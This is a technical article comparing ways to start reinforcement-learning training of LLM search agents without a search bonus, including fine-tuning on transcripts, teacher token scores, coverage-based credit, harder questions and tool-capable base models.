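None of these tests involved a flat search bonus in a text agent. A developer who wanted to use the accuracy gap would need enough questions to measure it. With 500 questions and accuracies near 30%, each score has a standard error of about two points. If the two scores came from separate samples, a gap of less than about six points could be due to chance. Using the same questions for both scores usually makes the comparison more precise. Saving a checkpoint before removing the bonus would let the developer go back if the agent stopped searching.

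## Is a bonus needed, or are there better ways to start?

A developer who starts training without a search bonus never has to decide when to remove one. Other ways to start include fine-tuning the model on search transcripts, guiding it with a trained search model, rewarding what its searches find, choosing questions it can't answer from memory, and using a model that already calls tools well. Most of these need data or extra training, while a bonus needs only a small change to the reward. But several can teach things a bonus can't, such as how to write a good query.

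### Fine-tuning on search transcripts

A supervised cold start trains the model on examples of complete searches, from a well-formed query to an answer based on the results. Li and colleagues tabulate 15 training methods, mostly for search agents, and eight of them begin this way. For the other seven, the table lists only answer and format rewards, so many agents seem to manage without a supervised cold start or a search bonus. But the table isn't conclusive, because it leaves out R1-Searcher's bonus and could have missed others.

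Fine-tuning first makes most sense when right answers are very rare. The survey by Li and colleagues cites *WebSailor* (2025), which trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on hard web questions that take many searches. *WebSailor* compared reinforcement learning from the original model with reinforcement learning after a modest amount of fine-tuning on selected transcripts. The fine-tuned model ended up much better, and *WebSailor* attributes this to early reinforcement learning having almost no successes to learn from. The survey gives no figures for the difference.

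On ordinary multi-hop questions, the benefit looks much smaller. *R1-Searcher++*, from the developers of R1-Searcher, replaces the bonus stage with fine-tuning on 805 transcripts. To get these, the developers sampled transcripts, without needing a stronger model, and kept those that reached the right answer in the right format using both recalled and retrieved knowledge. Six passes through this data take only about 75 updates.

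The table shows what each stage contributed. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

| Training | Bamboogle, correct (%) | Bamboogle, searches | MuSiQue, correct (%) | MuSiQue, searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 45.6 | 0.94 | 19.4 | 1.03 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 56.8 | 1.96 | 31.6 | 2.49 |
| Both | 59.2 | 1.74 | 32.8 | 2.06 |

With the supervised stage added to reinforcement learning, the agent answered three more of the 125 Bamboogle questions correctly and six more of the 500 MuSiQue questions, which could easily be chance.

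The middle row is more relevant to the search bonus because its agent had neither a bonus nor a supervised cold start. The agent lost 2 points for each rollout with a formatting mistake, as in R1-Searcher, and earned extra for using fewer searches, but it still searched about twice per question. This is the closest available test of whether a Qwen model could have skipped R1-Searcher's first stage, and it suggests that an instruct model could have. It doesn't show whether the same is true of the base model that R1-Searcher used, or of Llama, which reportedly stopped searching.

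After the supervised stage, the model also searched less, about once per question. During reinforcement learning, the number of searches dipped slightly before it rose. Fine-tuning gives a model the search habits in its training transcripts, and these transcripts encouraged it to use its memory too.

A supervised cold start is harder to avoid when the format is complicated. *R2-Searcher* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter base model to extract facts from each set of results, judge whether they were sufficient, and then either answer or write a better query. The cold start used 1,617 examples written with the help of a stronger model, Qwen3-Max, and almost half of them covered only the first query. The researchers report that training was unstable without this stage, but they give no figures.

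Fine-tuning taught the model to search before it could answer well, which is also what a search bonus aims to do. After fine-tuning, the retrieved text contained the answer for 39.2% of questions, compared with 30.6% for standard retrieval, but exact match (EM) was lower, at 16.2% against 18.1%. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of questions with the answer in the retrieved text to 58.0% and EM to 38.1%.

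### When fine-tuning does damage

Besides requiring transcripts, fine-tuning can lower a model's accuracy. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four image models on examples of cropping, and each model's average accuracy fell by 3.0 to 8.7 points. Reinforcement learning on the answer reward brought only two of the four back above their original scores. The original models answered after a single look at the picture, so some of the drop may reflect the difficulty of working with crops.

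The fine-tuning recipe, however, caused most of the largest drop. The main recipe removed long and repetitive transcripts, leaving 6,057 of 7,267, and made five passes through them. A gentler recipe kept every transcript, ignored any turns after the sixth, and made two passes. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which originally scored 40.1%, the main recipe gave 31.4% and the gentler one 39.8%. Reinforcement learning with the answer reward didn't close the gap between the two recipes, which was 8.5 points before and 9.2 points after. The recipes differ in several ways, so it isn't clear which change mattered most.

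Developers also can't rely on the fine-tuning loss to catch this kind of damage. Chen and colleagues found that versions with a lower loss often repeated the same crops. They chose their starting model by running candidates on 20 held-out questions and checking, among other things, how often each produced valid calls and reached an answer. A developer of a text agent could easily do the same with search queries.

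### A teacher that scores every search token

Transcripts show a model what another model did, but not what to do after its own mistakes. Sun and colleagues address this in *MultiAgent-OPD* with a teacher that scores the Searchers' own rollouts. They first train a simple pair, one Searcher and one Answerer, then freeze that model and use it as the teacher. During team training, each token that a Searcher writes gets its own advantage:

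0.01 × log(teacher's probability / Searcher's probability)

Suppose a Searcher gave the next word of its query a probability of 0.2. If the teacher would have given it 0.6, the advantage is +0.011, and training makes the word more likely. If the teacher would have given it 0.05, the advantage is −0.014. Unlike an outcome reward, this comparison with the teacher provides a training signal even when all five rollouts of a question are wrong.

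The teacher has to know how to search, as a comparison of four versions of the team shows:

| Training signal for the Searchers | Average EM (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained teacher | 38.68 |
| Untrained teacher | 29.50 |
| None of their own | 29.82 |
| Outcome reward | 17.78 |

An untrained teacher was no better than no signal.

This method still uses a small search bonus, but applies it while training the teacher, an easier setting where a single Searcher works directly with an Answerer. It also needs two rounds of training. The teacher's two-role system already scored 36.07% with 2.86 searches per question. The full team scored 2.6 points higher but made almost twice as many searches. For a developer who wants a single search agent, training the teacher would be most of the work.

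Sun and colleagues also trained a version of the team that comes closer to testing a bonus. Its Searchers got 30% of their reward from the team's answer, 50% from a model's judgement of their reports, and 20% from a bonus for searching at least once. This team averaged 4.45 searches per question and scored 34.62%, while the team whose Searchers had only the outcome reward stopped searching. The bonus, the judgement of the reports, or both may have helped. The comparison also favours the team with the bonus, because the researchers tested it near its best checkpoint but tested the other team at step 500, after it had collapsed.

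### Credit for what a search finds

A reward for finding evidence can distinguish a good query from an empty one. Huang and colleagues built 14,000 questions from linked facts in Wikipedia and recorded which passages support each step, which let them measure coverage, the share of a question's steps for which the agent has retrieved the necessary passages. On the perfume question, the search that identifies Britney Spears would raise coverage from 0 to ½, the search for the birthplace would raise it to 1, and the unnecessary third search would leave it unchanged.

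They tested two ways to use this signal. One adds a quarter of the final coverage to the whole rollout's reward. The other gives credit only to the words of the query that found the evidence, based on how that query compares with searches at the same step in other rollouts.

All the versions used Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The answer reward alone gave an average F1 of 51.25%. Adding coverage to the rollout's reward raised this to 52.64%, and crediting individual queries raised it to 54.34%. When the researchers shuffled the credit among rollouts so that it no longer matched the right queries, F1 fell to 52.22%. Much of the benefit therefore depends on crediting the right queries. The researchers had also used the test questions to guide decisions during development, so the gains on new questions could be smaller.

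A simpler signal achieved almost three quarters of the gain without detailed annotations, reaching about 53.5% when credited to individual queries. It checks only whether the retrieved text contains the final answer, so it needs only the reference answers. A stricter version of coverage, which withholds credit for a step until the agent has found the evidence for the steps before it, did slightly worse than the simple signal.

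However, giving credit for individual queries does little to fix a cold start, because it compares searches only with other searches. It needs at least two rollouts that have reached the same search step, so if only one of five rollouts searches, that rollout gets no extra credit. Even when several search, the method doesn't favour searching over answering from memory. Adding coverage to the whole rollout's reward can do that, but only once a search finds something.

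The model in this study didn't need help to start searching. With the answer reward alone, it made 2.45 searches per question on a separate set of 1,200 questions. Adding credit for its queries barely changed that number, to 2.55, but raised average coverage from 27.5% to 32.0%. Search bonuses mostly increase the number of searches and do little to improve what they find. A developer could reasonably use a bonus first and retrieval credit later, although none of the studies cited here tests that combination.

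### Questions that memory can't answer

Changing the questions can make searching pay without changing the reward. Shi and colleagues built WebPuzzle, the training set for DeepDiver, from Wikipedia and from web pages retrieved for users of a commercial assistant. A language model wrote two kinds of question:

- Cross-page questions combine facts from several web pages. One asks for the price of a particular night ticket to a Halloween event in Shenzhen.
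- Riddles describe something through vague clues. One describes a Chinese social media app whose new users called themselves "refugees" after a US ban, and the answer is Xiaohongshu.

The researchers then ran DeepSeek-R1 four times on each of the 23,684 questions. It was right every time on 34% of them and never right on 31%. They used these results to mix difficulty levels and avoid batches in which every rollout fails. They selected about 7,000 questions from the full set, 2,000 for the supervised cold start and 5,000 for reinforcement learning.

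Harder questions don't necessarily encourage more searching, though. In the two-choice model, the incentive to search depends on how much searching improves accuracy, and prompting an untrained Qwen model to search helped almost four times as much on short factual questions as on WebPuzzle's. Questions about obscure facts that are easy to look up may therefore be best for a cold start, with riddles added once the agent can search.

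A more direct filter tests the model's memory. Li and colleagues report that the developers of DeepResearcher dropped any question that the base model answered correctly within ten attempts. A question that the model gets right 10% of the time has a 65% chance of being removed, and one it gets right 30% of the time has a 97% chance. The filter takes ten short rollouts per question and no human labour. It doesn't test whether the search tool can find the answer, so developers also need to check that the necessary documents are available.

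The evidence that better questions can replace a bonus is indirect. R1-Searcher searched more when its training included difficult questions, and the video agent in ParaVT kept using its tool when the overview showed fewer frames. DeepDiver doesn't isolate the effect of better questions, because it also used a conditional bonus and a supervised cold start on about 5,500 examples.

### Starting from a model that already calls tools

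Many recent open models can call tools before search-agent training begins. This removes much of the cold-start problem, because GRPO can compare rollouts with and without a search from the first step. The calls are also more likely to be valid, and if the model answers better with a search than from memory, the answer reward favours searching from the beginning.

Sun and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both used Qwen3-4B-Instruct in 2026, and it seems to start in this position. In the simple Searcher–Answerer system, the untrained model failed to give a usable answer in only 3.4% of rollouts. As a single agent, it still searched regularly after training on the answer reward alone.

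But the team that stopped searching also started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, so a model that is good at calling tools at the start may still stop calling them. The newer of ParaVT's two video models also stopped after a strong start. The single agent's result is only partly reassuring, because one pass through its training questions takes only about 110 steps, although its batches were four times as large as the team's.

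A model like this mostly doesn't have the problem that a bonus at the start would address. Monitoring the search rate throughout training and saving checkpoints would be more useful. None of the studies cited here tests a search bonus on the largest recent open models, which are probably even less likely to need one.

### When a plain bonus is still reasonable

None of the studies cited here compares all these starts on one model with the same training budget. The closest comparison comes from Sun and colleagues, who trained several systems from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and tested them on the same questions:

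| System | Extra help with searching | Average EM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, single agent | None | 33.39 |
| Team with a judge | Judge's score and a search bonus | 34.62 |
| One Searcher and one Answerer | Small search bonus | 36.07 |
| DeSA, single agent | Recall reward before the answer reward | 36.96 |
| Team with a trained teacher | Teacher's score for each token | 38.68 |

The ranking doesn't show which start is best, because the systems also differ in their number of roles and their search limits. But a single agent with a recall stage came within two points of the most elaborate system. As in the original DeSA paper, about 60% of DeSA's lead over Search-R1 came from Bamboogle.

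A different start can be combined with a reward for searching. After their supervised stage, Zhang and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the reward for rollouts that gave a wrong answer after only one search. Removing this penalty lowered average EM from 38.1% to 33.2%, and the share of questions with a successful retrieval from 58.0% to 47.9%. The test covers seven question sets and is much larger than Dao and Le's test of a retry bonus, which used 32 questions. The penalty is also sensibly targeted, because it has no effect when every answer is right and encourages a second search when the model is failing. But the model already searches before the penalty is applied, so the test doesn't show that a bonus for the first search is useful.

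A plain bonus for the first search makes most sense when a developer has no transcripts and can't easily collect them. *R1-Searcher++* shows that a model can generate its own transcripts, but only if it sometimes searches and then answers correctly. Suppose a base model searches in 5% of its rollouts and one in ten of those reaches the right answer. Collecting 805 successful transcripts would then take about 161,000 attempts. A bonus can reward any rollout that includes a search, even if the answer is wrong, and 56% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain at least one such rollout.

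The call format should also be simple enough for the model to get right by following the prompt. A query between two tags usually is, but the structured Hermes calls that Zhao and colleagues' base model couldn't get right are too complex, and so are elaborate routines like the one in *R2-Searcher*. In those cases, a few hundred good transcripts will probably help more than a bonus, even if a stronger model has to write them.
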